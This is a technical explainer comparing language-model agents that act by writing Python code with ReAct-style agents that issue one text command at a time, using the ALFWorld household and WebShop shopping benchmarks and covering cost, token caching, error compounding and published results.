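# Language-model agents that act by running code, compared with agents that act one text command at a time, on web and household tasks

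## How the two kinds of agent work, and the tests used to compare them

A language-model agent is software that lets a large language model act on something outside itself, such as a website, a computer's files or a simulated house. The model only takes in text and puts out text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the prompt, extracts an action from the model's output, executes that action and adds the result to the next prompt. In *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of such systems, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the model "stateless", meaning that it retains nothing between requests. The harness therefore has to store anything the agent carries from one step to the next.

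In one common agent design, the text-only action loop, each request to the model (a model call) produces a single command, such as `go to fridge 1`, and the harness adds the environment's reply to the prompt before the next call. In the other, each call produces a program, usually in Python, that can issue many commands, branch on the replies and keep results in variables. Much of the work comparing the two designs uses two simulated environments: ALFWorld, where the agent does household chores, and WebShop, where it shops online.

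### Text commands and the ReAct loop

Number the rounds of the loop *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In round *t* the environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the model produces an action $a_t$ from its context, which is the whole history so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

In this basic loop, the model must choose the next command from a long history without first working through the problem in writing. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for reasoning and acting, lets the model write out its reasoning. If $A$ is the set of commands that the environment accepts, ReAct enlarges it to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of ordinary language. An action from $L$ is called a thought. A thought doesn't change the environment, but it is added to the context, where later calls can use it. The agent then cycles through thought, action and observation. For question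 answering, thoughts and actions strictly alternate. For ALFWorld and WebShop, the model writes a thought only where one seems useful. In the ALFWorld prompts, each thought takes its own turn and receives the reply "OK."

One ALFWorld game from the paper shows how writing a thought can help an agent. The task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. An agent without thoughts, called Act, found the knife, carried it to another countertop and tried to clean it there, away from any sink. The environment returned "Nothing happens", and the agent kept repeating the same few commands. After picking up the knife, the ReAct agent wrote that it should go to the sink next, and it finished the task.

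With Google's PaLM-540B and two solved games in the prompt, ReAct completed 71% of ALFWorld's test tasks under the best of six prompts, compared with 45% for the best Act prompt, which left out the thoughts. ReAct averaged 57% across its six prompts, and its worst prompt reached 48%, still higher than Act's best. On WebShop, with one solved example in the prompt, ReAct completed 40.0% of tasks and Act completed 30.1%.

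The cause of those gains is less clear. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld results to the close resemblance between the solved examples in the prompt and the task under test, rather than to the interleaving of thought and action or the content of the thoughts. It reports that small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, make the agent perform worse. The explanation fits the set-up, since the ReAct prompts for a cleaning task contained two solved cleaning tasks, which already showed the steps (find, wash, place). A sample program for the task type would give a code-writing agent the same help, so a comparison of the two designs has to give both equivalent examples.

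Newer models may also need the written thoughts less. In *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a ReAct agent with a variant without thinking, both on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. On ALFWorld, ReAct completed 75.4% of tasks and the variant 73.1%, a difference of three games. On WebShop, the variant did better, 37% to 30%. The researchers ran each task once, so the ALFWorld difference could easily be noise, but it is much smaller than the 2022 gap.

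### Code actions and the persistent interpreter

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) kept the loop but had the model write every action on the environment in Python. Their design, CodeAct, runs the code in an interpreter and returns the output, including any error message, as the next observation. The model can still reason in words first. On tasks that need several tools, this format worked better for most of the models they tested than plain text or JSON, a structured data format that many tool-using agents rely on.

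Supporters of code actions expect them to work better than text commands for several reasons. Language models are trained on a great deal of code, whereas a command format invented for one benchmark is new to them. An agent that writes Python can use existing libraries, and it can learn what went wrong from Python's error messages, so nobody has to write that feedback by hand. Code can also include loops and conditions and pass the output of one call to the next, so one action can do what would otherwise take several.

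A persistent REPL (read-eval-print loop) runs each piece of code and keeps the variables and functions that the code defined, as a Python notebook does. A list that the agent builds in its second call is still available in its ninth. If the harness started a new interpreter for each call, the agent would have to print the list and type it out again in the next program.

An agent that runs code can keep information both in its context, which the model processes at every call, and in the interpreter's memory, whose contents reach the model only when the code prints them. For example, a program can load fifty product descriptions into a variable and print three lines, and the model sees only those three lines. Fu and colleagues list this statefulness among the main properties that make code useful inside a harness, along with being executable by machines and open to inspection by people or programs.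 Some later designs also let the code make new model calls to work on parts of the task.

In a simulated house or shop, the harness gives a code-running agent a Python function that sends one command to the environment and returns the reply as a string. This function is named `act` in the example that follows.

### One household task, done both ways

The kitchen below is invented, though the commands and replies (down to "a apple") follow ALFWorld's wording. The task is to put a clean apple in the fridge. A text-only loop with thoughts might go like this, with the agent's output after the `>` sign:

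```
> think: Apples tend to be on counters, in cabinets or on the table.
OK.
> go to countertop 1
You arrive at loc 3. On the countertop 1, you see a mug 1, and a spoon 2.
> go to cabinet 1
You arrive at loc 7. The cabinet 1 is closed.
> open cabinet 1
You open the cabinet 1. In it, you see a plate 1.
> go to diningtable 1
You arrive at loc 5. On the diningtable 1, you see a apple 2, and a bread 1.
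> take apple 2 from diningtable 1
You pick up the apple 2 from the diningtable 1.
> think: Next the sink, then the fridge.
OK.
> go to sinkbasin 1
You arrive at loc 2. On the sinkbasin 1, you see a cup 1.
> clean apple 2 with sinkbasin 1
You clean the apple 2 using the sinkbasin 1.
> go to fridge 1
You arrive at loc 9. The fridge 1 is closed.
> open fridge 1
You open the fridge 1. In it, you see a egg 1.
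> put apple 2 in/on fridge 1
You put the apple 2 in/on the fridge 1.
```

That makes ten environment steps (commands that the simulated house executes) and two thoughts, each from its own model call, so twelve calls. A code-writing agent in the same kitchen might begin with this program:

```python
places = ["countertop 1", "cabinet 1", "diningtable 1", "drawer 1"]
found = None
for place in places:
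    reply = act("go to " + place)
    if "closed" in reply:
        reply = act("open " + place)
    if " apple " in reply:
        found = place
        break
print(found, "->", reply)
```

The interpreter prints one line:

```
diningtable 1 -> You arrive at loc 5. On the diningtable 1, you see a apple 2, and a bread 1.
```

With that line in its context, the model writes a second program:

```python
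for command in ["take apple 2 from " + found,
                "go to sinkbasin 1",
                "clean apple 2 with sinkbasin 1",
                "go to fridge 1",
                "open fridge 1",
                "put apple 2 in/on fridge 1"]:
    print(act(command))
```

The house executes the same ten commands in the same order, but the agent makes two model calls instead of twelve.

The first program checks each reply to choose its next command, opening anything that is closed and stopping when a reply mentions an apple. The model wrote these checks in advance, so they depend on how well it predicted the replies. If it had tested for `"apple 1"`, the loop would have missed the apple on the table, which is number 2. The second program runs six commands that the model fixed in advance, without checking the results in between. If the first command had failed, the other five would still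 have run, even though the agent wasn't holding an apple.

The variable `found` carries over from one program to the next, which requires a persistent interpreter. This saves almost nothing here, because the printed line already included the place name. Keeping variables would matter more if the agent had recorded everything it saw on the way, in case the next task required the spoon.

These features can be separated. A harness could let a text agent submit a list of six commands in one call, without Python. A code agent could write programs of one command each, and would then behave much like the text agent. When a code agent outperforms a text agent in an experiment, the two differ in format, number of actions per call and memory, so the result alone cannot show which difference caused the gain.

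### ALFWorld

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) combines ALFRED, a collection of household tasks in a 3D simulator, with TextWorld, an engine for text adventure games. It has a text game to match each ALFRED scene, so that an agent can learn in text and then act in the 3D version. Language-model studies mostly use only the text version.

A game opens with a list of the room's receptacles (cabinets, tables, sinks, the fridge and so on), followed by the goal. The list leaves out what the receptacles hold. To find out, the agent must go to each one and open it if it is closed. Because of this partial observability, most games require a search. Common sense about where people keep things shortens the search considerably, which is one reason language models did well on the test.

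The agent has a small set of commands. It can go to a receptacle, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and examine things, and check what it is carrying. Heating or cleaning takes one command, whereas it takes several movements in the 3D simulator. Replies come from fixed templates, and a failed command returns "Nothing happens" without a reason. This regularity is convenient for a code agent, because a string test that works at one cabinet works at all of them, and the agent can detect failure by checking for that phrase.

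There are six types of task. Most studies report results on the "unseen" test set, which has 134 games in rooms that do not occur among the 3,553 training games. A "seen" set of 140 games reuses training rooms with the objects rearranged. The table gives the number of test games of each type, along with ReAct success rates from Yao and colleagues (2022, averaged over six prompts) and Zhu and colleagues (2026).

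| Task type | Typical goal | Test games | ReAct, PaLM-540B, 2022 | ReAct, gpt-4.1-mini, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | put a plate on the coffee table | 24 | 65% | 83.3% |
| Examine in light | look at a book under the lamp | 18 | 55% | 50.0% |
| Clean and place | put a clean apple in the fridge | 31 | 39% | 96.8% |
| Heat and place | put a hot mug on the coffee table | 23 | 83% | 78.3% |
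| Cool and place | put a cool tomato on the counter | 21 | 76% | 71.4% |
| Pick two and place | put two pencils in a drawer | 17 | 24% | 52.9% |
| All | | 134 | 57% | 75.4% |

With so few games, the percentages are coarse. One game is worth 0.75 points overall and almost 6 points in the pick-two row. At a true success rate of 75%, a single run over 134 games has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so two agents five points apart may be equally good. The best scores are also already close to 100%. Zhu and colleagues raised their ReAct agent from 75.4% to 96.3% by giving it a library of written advice drawn from earlier games, and another of their agents reached 97.8% with the same kind of library. Neither agent used code actions. A gain from 75% to 95% is real, but several quite different changes to an agent can produce it.

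Studies usually stop a game after 50 environment steps. Shridhar and colleagues set that limit for their training episodes, and later work also used it for testing. It can be too low, because a game may have more than 50 locations, and Yao and colleagues note in the ReAct paper that even an expert policy may need more than 50 steps. A comparison with code agents therefore depends on what the test harness counts as a step. If it counts every command inside a program, the apple task takes ten steps for either agent. If it counts each program as one step, the code agent uses only two and could search the house several times before reaching the limit. For the text agent, it similarly matters whether a thought counts as a step.

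### WebShop

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop*, a simulated shop with 1,181,436 products taken from Amazon. They paid crowd workers to write 12,087 shopping instructions, 500 of which form the test set. One instruction asks for a black-and-blue sneaker for rainy weather with "puffy soles", for less than 90 dollars. Shunyu Yao is the first author of both *WebShop* and *ReAct*.

The site has four kinds of page: a search page, a results page, a page for each item, and sub-pages with an item's details. On the search page the agent can only issue a query, as in `search[waterproof sneaker]`. On all other pages it can only click buttons, which let it choose a product, select an option such as colour or size, go back, or buy. Only the item page has the buy button. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that kept trying to buy from a details page until it ran out of steps.

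A purchase ends the episode, so an agent that buys the first plausible result cannot use anything it might have learned by looking further. In one example from the ReAct paper, two agents had to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for under 50 dollars. The agent that did not write out its reasoning opened the first result, a 100-pack at 85 dollars, and bought it without choosing a flavour, for a reward of 0.125. The ReAct agent wrote out why the first two results were wrong, opened the third, selected the flavour and pack size, and earned the full reward of 1.

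WebShop computes that reward automatically. Suppose the instruction calls for $n_{att}$ attributes and $n_{opt}$ options, and the purchase matches $m_{att}$ and $m_{opt}$ of them. Let $p$ be 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. Then

$$r = r_{type} \cdot \frac{m_{att} + m_{opt} + p}{n_{att} + n_{opt} + 1}$$

where $r_{type}$ is a text-matching factor that marks down products of the wrong kind, so that butter earns little when the instruction describes plant-based meat. The sneaker instruction has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole) and one option (the colour), which makes the denominator 4. An agent that buys a suitable shoe at a good price and forgets to select the colour earns 3/4.

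Papers that test agents on WebShop report a score, which is the average reward times 100, and a success rate, which is the share of purchases that earn the full reward of 1. A purchase that earns 0.75 because the agent forgot to choose the colour counts towards the score but not as a success. The two numbers can therefore move in opposite directions. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned their WebShop agent with reinforcement learning, its score rose from 59.9 to 62.4, but its success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7% because it explored less and chose options worse. Expert human shoppers scored 82.1 and succeeded 59.6% of the time. A paper that reports only one of the two numbers may leave out a drop in the other.

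Language-model studies usually stop a WebShop episode after 15 actions. This limit is fairly reasonable, since the expert shoppers visited 11.3 pages on average, though one visited 114 before buying. Many studies also run fewer than the 500 test goals to save money. Zhu and colleagues used 100 tasks, where a success rate near 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and their figures are not directly comparable with those from the full set.

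WebShop poses a different problem for a code agent than ALFWorld does. Looping over search results is easy, but it is hard to write a string test that decides which product fits. The attributes that determine the reward are hidden, and shoppers paraphrase them, so a test for "puffy soles" would miss a page that offers a "soft sole". In an experiment in the WebShop paper, an oracle with access to the hidden reward tried every result and every combination of options for a single query. With the instruction text as its query, it succeeded on 85.4% of the goals, compared with 9.6% for a simple rule that bought the first result. The right product is therefore usually somewhere in the first search. A program can search as thoroughly as the oracle, although this would take hundreds or thousands of steps, which a 15-action limit would forbid. It cannot see the hidden reward, however, so the model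 still has to judge which product matches.

### What a paper means by "ReAct"

Most studies of either kind of agent include a baseline called ReAct, but agents with that name do not all work the same way. The original paper used the name for agents that wrote thoughts between text commands or Wikipedia look-ups, and many authors still use it that way. Zhu and colleagues describe ReAct as a common backbone for text-based agents, and their baseline issues commands for household and shopping tasks.

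Other papers use "ReAct" for any agent that alternates reasoning and action, whatever form the action takes. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "ReAct-style" this way, and it also tests on ALFWorld and WebShop, with models as recent as GPT-5.2. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026), a paper on malicious AI models, lists a code interpreter among the tools that a ReAct agent may call. By that description, a CodeAct agent that writes a sentence of reasoning before each program is also a ReAct agent.

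A claim that a code agent "beats ReAct" may compare programs with single text commands, or it may compare two code-writing agents, in which case it is not evidence about text commands. Reading the ReAct agent's prompt is usually a faster way to tell which than reading the paper's description of its methods. The ALFWorld prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), for example, lists ten skills, from `go to` to `look`, and instructs the model to return only a skill after the word "Action:". An agent with that prompt acts only through text commands, whatever a results table calls it. If the prompt offers a Python tool instead, the next things to check are whether variables persist between calls and how many environment commands a single program can issue.

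## What code can save and what it can break: counting calls, tokens and errors

In the kitchen example, the code agent made two model calls and the text agent made twelve. How much money that saves depends on what each call costs. Providers charge by the token, a word fragment of a few characters, and charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input).

### The cost of one search

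Suppose the kitchen has ten receptacles and the apple is in the last one. The prompt, with its instructions and solved example, is 1,500 tokens long, and each turn adds 100 tokens for the command and the reply. A text-only loop makes ten calls to visit all ten places. Its first call reads 1,500 tokens, its second 1,600 and its tenth 2,400, which adds up to 19,500. For a prompt of $P$ tokens and $d$ tokens added per turn, $n$ calls read

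$$nP + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. The first term is the prompt, which the model rereads at every call, and it makes up 15,000 of the 19,500. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns and catches up with the first at 31 calls. At 50 calls, the total is 197,500.

An agent can loop over the receptacles in one program, using one call to write it and another to read its output. If the program takes 120 tokens and prints a 30-token line, the model reads 1,500 tokens in the first call and 1,650 in the second. The total of 3,150 is about a sixth of the text loop's total, which is itself slightly too low because it leaves out the eleventh call, which reads the tenth reply.

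However, an apple in the last place is the worst case for a text agent. If the apple is equally likely to be in any of the ten places and the agent stops when it finds it, the text agent reads 9,900 tokens on average, and a model that guesses well reads fewer. But if five of the ten places are closed cabinets, a full search takes the text agent 15 calls and 33,000 tokens, while the code agent still makes two calls.

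### Prompt caching and reasoning tokens

Providers charge less for repeated input. A model computes intermediate results for each token in a prompt, and the provider can store these and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. A text-only loop benefits because it only adds to the end of its prompt. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing a token for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.1 times the normal price on most Claude models and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times for storage on its models from GPT-5.6 onward, and 0.1 or 0.05 times for reading.

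If cache reads are billed at 0.1 times the ordinary input price, the text loop's search stores 2,400 tokens and reads back 17,100, which costs as much as 4,710 ordinary input tokens. The program's two calls cost as much as 2,213. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* says that processing a long conversation scales linearly rather than quadratically when the cache works. The bill still includes the quadratic term, at a tenth of its size or less.

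Output tokens change the comparison again because Anthropic charges five times as much for them as for input tokens. Ten short commands and one short program contain about the same number of visible tokens, but many models also write hidden reasoning before each answer. At 200 reasoning tokens per call, the text loop's ten calls produce 2,000 and the program's two calls produce 400. The table leaves out visible output and gives all costs as multiples of the price of one ordinary input token.

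| What the total includes | Text loop, ten calls | Program, two calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input without caching | 19,500 | 3,150 | 6.2 |
| Input, cached tokens at 0.1 | 4,710 | 2,213 | 2.1 |
| Input, cached tokens at 0.025 | 3,428 | 2,100 | 1.6 |
| Input, cached tokens at 0.1, plus reasoning | 14,710 | 4,213 | 3.5 |

In the last row the code agent could spend about 2,100 more reasoning tokens on planning its program before the saving disappeared.

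Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, similarly broke down the cost of real ALFWorld games. On the 134 unseen games, they compared ReAct with an agent that submits up to five text commands per call and checks the replies as they come in. Without caching, the batching agent cost 70% as much as ReAct with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 59% as much with a 9-billion-parameter one. With caching, it cost 65% and 53% as much. Caching increased the relative saving here, whereas it reduces it in the apple search. That can happen when batching cuts reasoning by a larger proportion than input, and most of the saving in these games came from reasoning tokens. The batching agent wrote plain text commands, so a harness can save this much without Python.

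Caching also makes loops cheaper in practice. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) tested a web-research agent on four models and found that caching lowered the cost by 41% to 80%. Most of the saving came from their 10,000-token system prompt, so a 1,500-token prompt would benefit less. Caching shortened the wait for the first output token by only 6% to 31%, and a cached text loop still takes time because each call has to wait for the one before it.

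The cache can also fail without anyone noticing. Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't cache prompts shorter than 4,096 tokens, so the whole apple search would run at full price on it, with no error message. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents, and 108 of them had produced no error. PrivateGPT, a tool for questioning private documents, had the same kind of fault because it put the exact time at the front of its system prompt, so no two prompts began alike. A study that reports a ReAct baseline's cost in dollars should therefore also report how many input tokens came from the cache, because a broken cache would make the code agent look better than it is.

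*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) reports larger savings in a pre-registered experiment with three open-weight models on 119 simulated office tasks, such as looking up invoices and updating tickets. Agents that wrote scripts used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than agents that called one tool at a time. Part of the saving came from shorter prompts rather than fewer calls, because the one-at-a-time agents carried the descriptions of all 42 tools in every prompt, while the scripting agents looked up only the tools they needed. Short tasks may bring no saving. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), a study of robot agents, reports that an episode on its simplest tasks cost $0.96 with the code agent and $0.94 with the tool-calling agent.

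### Blind batches and programs that check

The second program in the kitchen example was a blind batch, in which the model chooses several actions in one call and the harness runs them without using the replies. When writing the fifth command, the model has the first four in its context but not the replies to them. If each command written this way is right with probability 0.97, independently of the others, then five in a row are right with probability $0.97^5 \approx 0.86$. For the six commands of the apple program, the probability is 0.83.

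The formula $p^n$ assumes that accuracy $p$ is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Under these assumptions, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the number of steps at which the success rate falls to one half, $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$, which is about 23 steps when $p = 0.97$ and 69 when $p = 0.99$.

Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of software requests, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments, so the formula predicts a 35% pass rate for chains of twenty. It passed 72.7%, in part because the graders did not recheck every intermediate step. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one Qwen model solved 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. Its errors may have been correlated,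 since an agent that starts from a wrong idea tends to keep it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats $p^n$ only as a baseline. The 86% is likewise only a rough estimate of how often a five-command batch runs without a fault.

A fault matters more in some environments than in others. A failed ALFWorld command changes nothing, so the agent can usually recover in its next call. Even if one batch in seven needs an extra call, batching still takes far fewer calls than sending five commands separately. A faulty WebShop batch that ends in a purchase can't be repaired. Zhu, Che and colleagues describe a case in between, from a simulator of school science experiments. The agent tried to put a glass cup into a closed oven, and the command failed. The next command in the batch then switched on the empty oven.

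A conditional program, by contrast, uses the replies. The apple program needs only a small addition:

```python
def do(command):
    reply = act(command)
    if "Nothing happens" in reply:
        raise RuntimeError("failed: " + command)
    return reply
```

If the program sends each command through `do`, it stops at the first failure, and the model's next prompt contains the command that failed. The check can't detect a wrong command that succeeds. String tests can also match the wrong object, as when a program searching for a pen with `"pen" in reply` stops at a pencil.

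The model also has to know what a reply will look like before it can write the test. Rai removed the descriptions of what each tool returns from the scripting agents' prompts. Success fell from 89% to 66% for Google's Gemma-4-26B and from 56% to 16% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano. Both then did worse than when they called one tool at a time, which gave 87% and 36%. Qwen3.8-27B, the strongest of the three, lost only two points. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand, and the 119 tasks came from 21 templates, so the size of these drops may not carry over to other tools. In ALFWorld, a solved example in the prompt gives the agent the same information.

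A loop also changes how errors combine. If a text agent misreads 3% of replies and never recovers, it gets through ten receptacles without a mistake 74% of the time. A program uses the same test on all ten, so the test is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them. The program therefore does better if the model writes a correct test more than 74% of the time, or more than 94% of the time for a search of two receptacles. Text agents recover from some errors, so the real thresholds are higher, but the program's advantage should still grow with the length of the search.

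### Six possible sources of gain

The table lists six hypotheses about why a code agent might do better than a text agent, each with an experiment that would test it separately.

| Hypothesis | How it would help | How to test it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer calls | One call covers many commands, which saves tokens and avoids call limits | Let a text agent submit lists of commands |
| Loops that keep their place | The interpreter counts, so the agent skips nothing and repeats nothing | Vary the number of places to search |
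| Exact storage in variables | The model does not have to copy values from its prompt | Restart the interpreter before every call |
| Error messages | Python reports the faulty line and the type of fault | Replace each message with the word "error" |
| Shorter context | Only what the code prints enters the prompt | Print every reply in full |
| Sub-calls | A fresh call handles one part of the task with a short prompt | Remove sub-calls, or give them to a text agent |

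Fewer calls should mostly lower the cost. They raise the success rate only when the agent would otherwise run out of calls. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, for example, the code agent solved 96 task instances that the tool-calling agent did not, and in 52 of these the tool-calling agent had used up its model calls.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A Python loop with one variable does this task perfectly. However, these models answered without reasoning first. Models that reason did far better, and GPT-5 could add up more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn. Loops and variables may therefore help current models only a little on a search of ten or twenty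 places.

The same researchers also separated the effect of the context's length from the effect of its contents. When they rewrote the earlier turns so that every answer was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect up to turn 100. When they inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy dropped, even for the largest models. They call this effect self-conditioning and also found it in ALFWorld and WebShop. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show it. A code agent whose model doesn't use reasoning could therefore gain by keeping failed attempts out of its prompt, even if the prompt is not much shorter.

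Python's error messages describe mistakes in the program, such as an undefined variable, which a text agent never makes. When a command fails in an ALFWorld kitchen, the code agent gets the same "Nothing happens" as the text agent. Error messages there would therefore be useful largely for fixing problems that writing code introduced.

Some of the gain may also come from the models' familiarity with Python, which would help even when a program contains a single command. But *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) notes that CodeAct's gains were concentrated in tasks that run tools in parallel or combine their outputs. This is some evidence that familiarity with Python isn't the main cause, because if it were, single-tool tasks should have improved by a similar amount.

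### Three weaknesses of code, and what they predict

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models*, name three weaknesses of agents that plan by writing code. Their agent, REPL-Plan, uses sub-calls to get around them.

Some parts of a task are fuzzy, meaning they need judgement that is hard to write as code, such as choosing the product that best matches a shopper's request. Code also tends to be written from the bottom up. Before the agent can write the main program, it has to define the functions the program will use and plan for every result they might return. Finally, code has bugs, and even skilled programmers rarely write a correct program on the first attempt.

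ALFWorld avoids most of this, because a few string tests cover its templated replies. The main judgement is where to look first, and the model can make it when it writes the list of places to search. A bug usually adds one call, because failed commands do no harm. Code should save many calls in ALFWorld because much of the game is search. In the runs of Zhu, Che and colleagues, 76% to 80% of actions were information-seeking ones, whose results the agent could not predict. Code should raise the success rate less, since text agents with written advice already complete 96% to 98% of the games. The clearest improvement should come in the pick-two tasks, where ReAct on gpt-4.1-mini completed 53%. An agent that stores the contents of every receptacle it opens may already know where the second object is.

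WebShop is harder for code because matching a product to a request takes fuzzy judgement. Option names also differ between products, so a program that clicks `blue` fails on a shoe whose only blue option is `navy`. The agent may be unable to recover from a bug before the purchase. Code also has less repetition to eliminate. Liu and colleagues note that an agent that considers only the first three results can finish within ten actions, and that its success then depends mainly on how well the model understands the pages. Code without sub-calls should add little there.

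Code with sub-calls could help more when there are many products to compare. For example, a text agent comparing ten products makes one search, then opens and leaves each product. At 500 tokens per page, about the most that a WebShop page contains, this takes 21 calls and 136,500 input tokens. A program that sends each page to a sub-call with 300 tokens of instructions uses 12 calls and about 11,000 tokens. If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, the text agent's input still costs 2.6 times as much as the program's. However, both agents need the same 21 clicks and searches, so a 15-action limit that counts each one would stop either agent before it reached the eighth product.

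## Direct comparisons of text commands and code actions

One way to compare the two designs is to give a single model the same tasks twice, once with text commands and once with Python. Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for CodeAct, but on tool-use tasks rather than household chores or shopping. *RECODE* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared CodeAct with ReAct on both ALFWorld and WebShop, and which one did better depended on the model.

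### The CodeAct experiments of 2024

Wang and colleagues tested 17 models, all far less capable than today's. Eight had weights that anyone can download, and nine were proprietary, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model did the same tasks with its actions written in Python, in JSON, and in plain text, where the model writes a tool's name followed by its arguments.

In the first experiment, each task came from API-Bank, an existing test of tool use, and needed exactly one tool call, such as adding a meeting to a calendar. A program with a single call doesn't use loops or stored results, so Python could only have an advantage if the model was more familiar with it. Python showed little advantage. It was the best format for eight of the 17 models, and JSON or text was best for the other nine. Lemur-70B, the strongest open-weight model, got 58.6% of calls right in Python and 56.1% in text.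 A preview version of GPT-4 did better in JSON (82.7%) than in Python (76.7%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies behind proprietary models had trained them specifically to write JSON.

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the models on M³ToolEval, a set of 82 tasks they wrote that typically need several tools. The tasks cover web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing. The models saw no solved examples and had at most ten turns, each a single model call. Python programs could now contain loops and conditions. The table gives the success rate for six of the models, with the average number of turns in brackets.

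| Model | Python | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 74.4% (5.5) | 52.4% (7.6) | 53.7% (7.7) |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% (6.6) | 56.1% (7.6) | 45.1% (8.0) |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% (7.2) | 39.0% (8.3) | 29.3% (8.5) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 51.2% (7.0) | 26.8% (8.8) | 20.7% (9.2) |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% (8.8) | 31.7% (8.6) | 24.4% (8.9) |
| Lemur-70B | 13.4% (9.1) | 15.9% (9.3) | 12.2% (9.4) |

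Python was best, or tied for best, with 12 of the 17 models. Five of those 12 are open-weight models that could hardly do the tasks. One solved nothing in any format, and another solved 4.9% in each. The useful evidence therefore comes from the proprietary models, seven of which did best in Python. For the GPT-4 preview, the gap between Python and text was 17 of the 82 tasks, nearly three times its standard error.

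The turn counts overstate how much faster the Python agents worked. A run ended when the model gave the right answer or used up its ten turns, so an agent that failed more often also took more turns on average. If every failed run took all ten, the GPT-4 preview's successful runs averaged about 4 turns in Python and nearly 6 in text, which is still about a third fewer turns for Python.

The JSON and text prompts included an instruction to use one tool at a time, while the Python prompt encouraged loops. The 21-point gain could therefore come from the Python format, the freedom to act several times per call, or both. On API-Bank, where every format made one call, the same GPT-4 preview did slightly worse in Python than in JSON, so most of the gain probably came from acting several times per call. However, the two experiments used different tasks, and the study did not include a text agent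 that submits lists of commands, which would have tested this directly.

Neither experiment used ALFWorld or WebShop. Elsewhere in the paper, ALFWorld supplied 2,031 of the 7,139 training runs for a model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned, and it is part of the test collection MINT. The agents wrote code in both cases, so neither compares code with text commands.

### ReAct and CodeAct on ALFWorld and WebShop

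Yu and colleagues ran ReAct and CodeAct as baselines for their agent, ReCode, which writes a plan as unfinished functions and fills them in as it goes. They used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, and, in a separate part of the study, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The tasks were ALFWorld's 140 seen and 134 unseen games, 200 WebShop instructions, and 405 tasks from ScienceWorld, a simulated school laboratory in which the agent measures, heats and mixes things.

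All figures in the table are average rewards times 100. For ALFWorld this equals the success rate, because a game earns either 0 or 1. For WebShop it is the score, which includes partial credit. The Qwen rows show the model before any fine-tuning.

| Model | Agent | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | ReAct | 59.3 | 64.2 | 27.6 | 47.0 | 38.9 |
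| GPT-4o mini | CodeAct | 72.1 | 85.1 | 21.4 | 22.7 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ReAct | 85.7 | 85.1 | 39.7 | 24.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CodeAct | 52.9 | 63.4 | 43.7 | 23.9 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | ReAct | 90.7 | 88.1 | 22.9 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | CodeAct | 51.4 | 59.7 | 36.5 | 36.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ReAct | 57.9 | 62.7 | 32.3 | 19.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CodeAct | 67.9 | 69.4 | 37.4 | 13.5 | 9.3 |

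With GPT-4o mini, CodeAct completed 114 of the 134 unseen ALFWorld games and ReAct completed 86. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct completed 114 and CodeAct 85. With DeepSeek-V3.1, ReAct completed 118 and CodeAct 80. On WebShop, GPT-4o mini did better with ReAct, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 did better with CodeAct. Qwen2.5-7B did better with CodeAct on both benchmarks.

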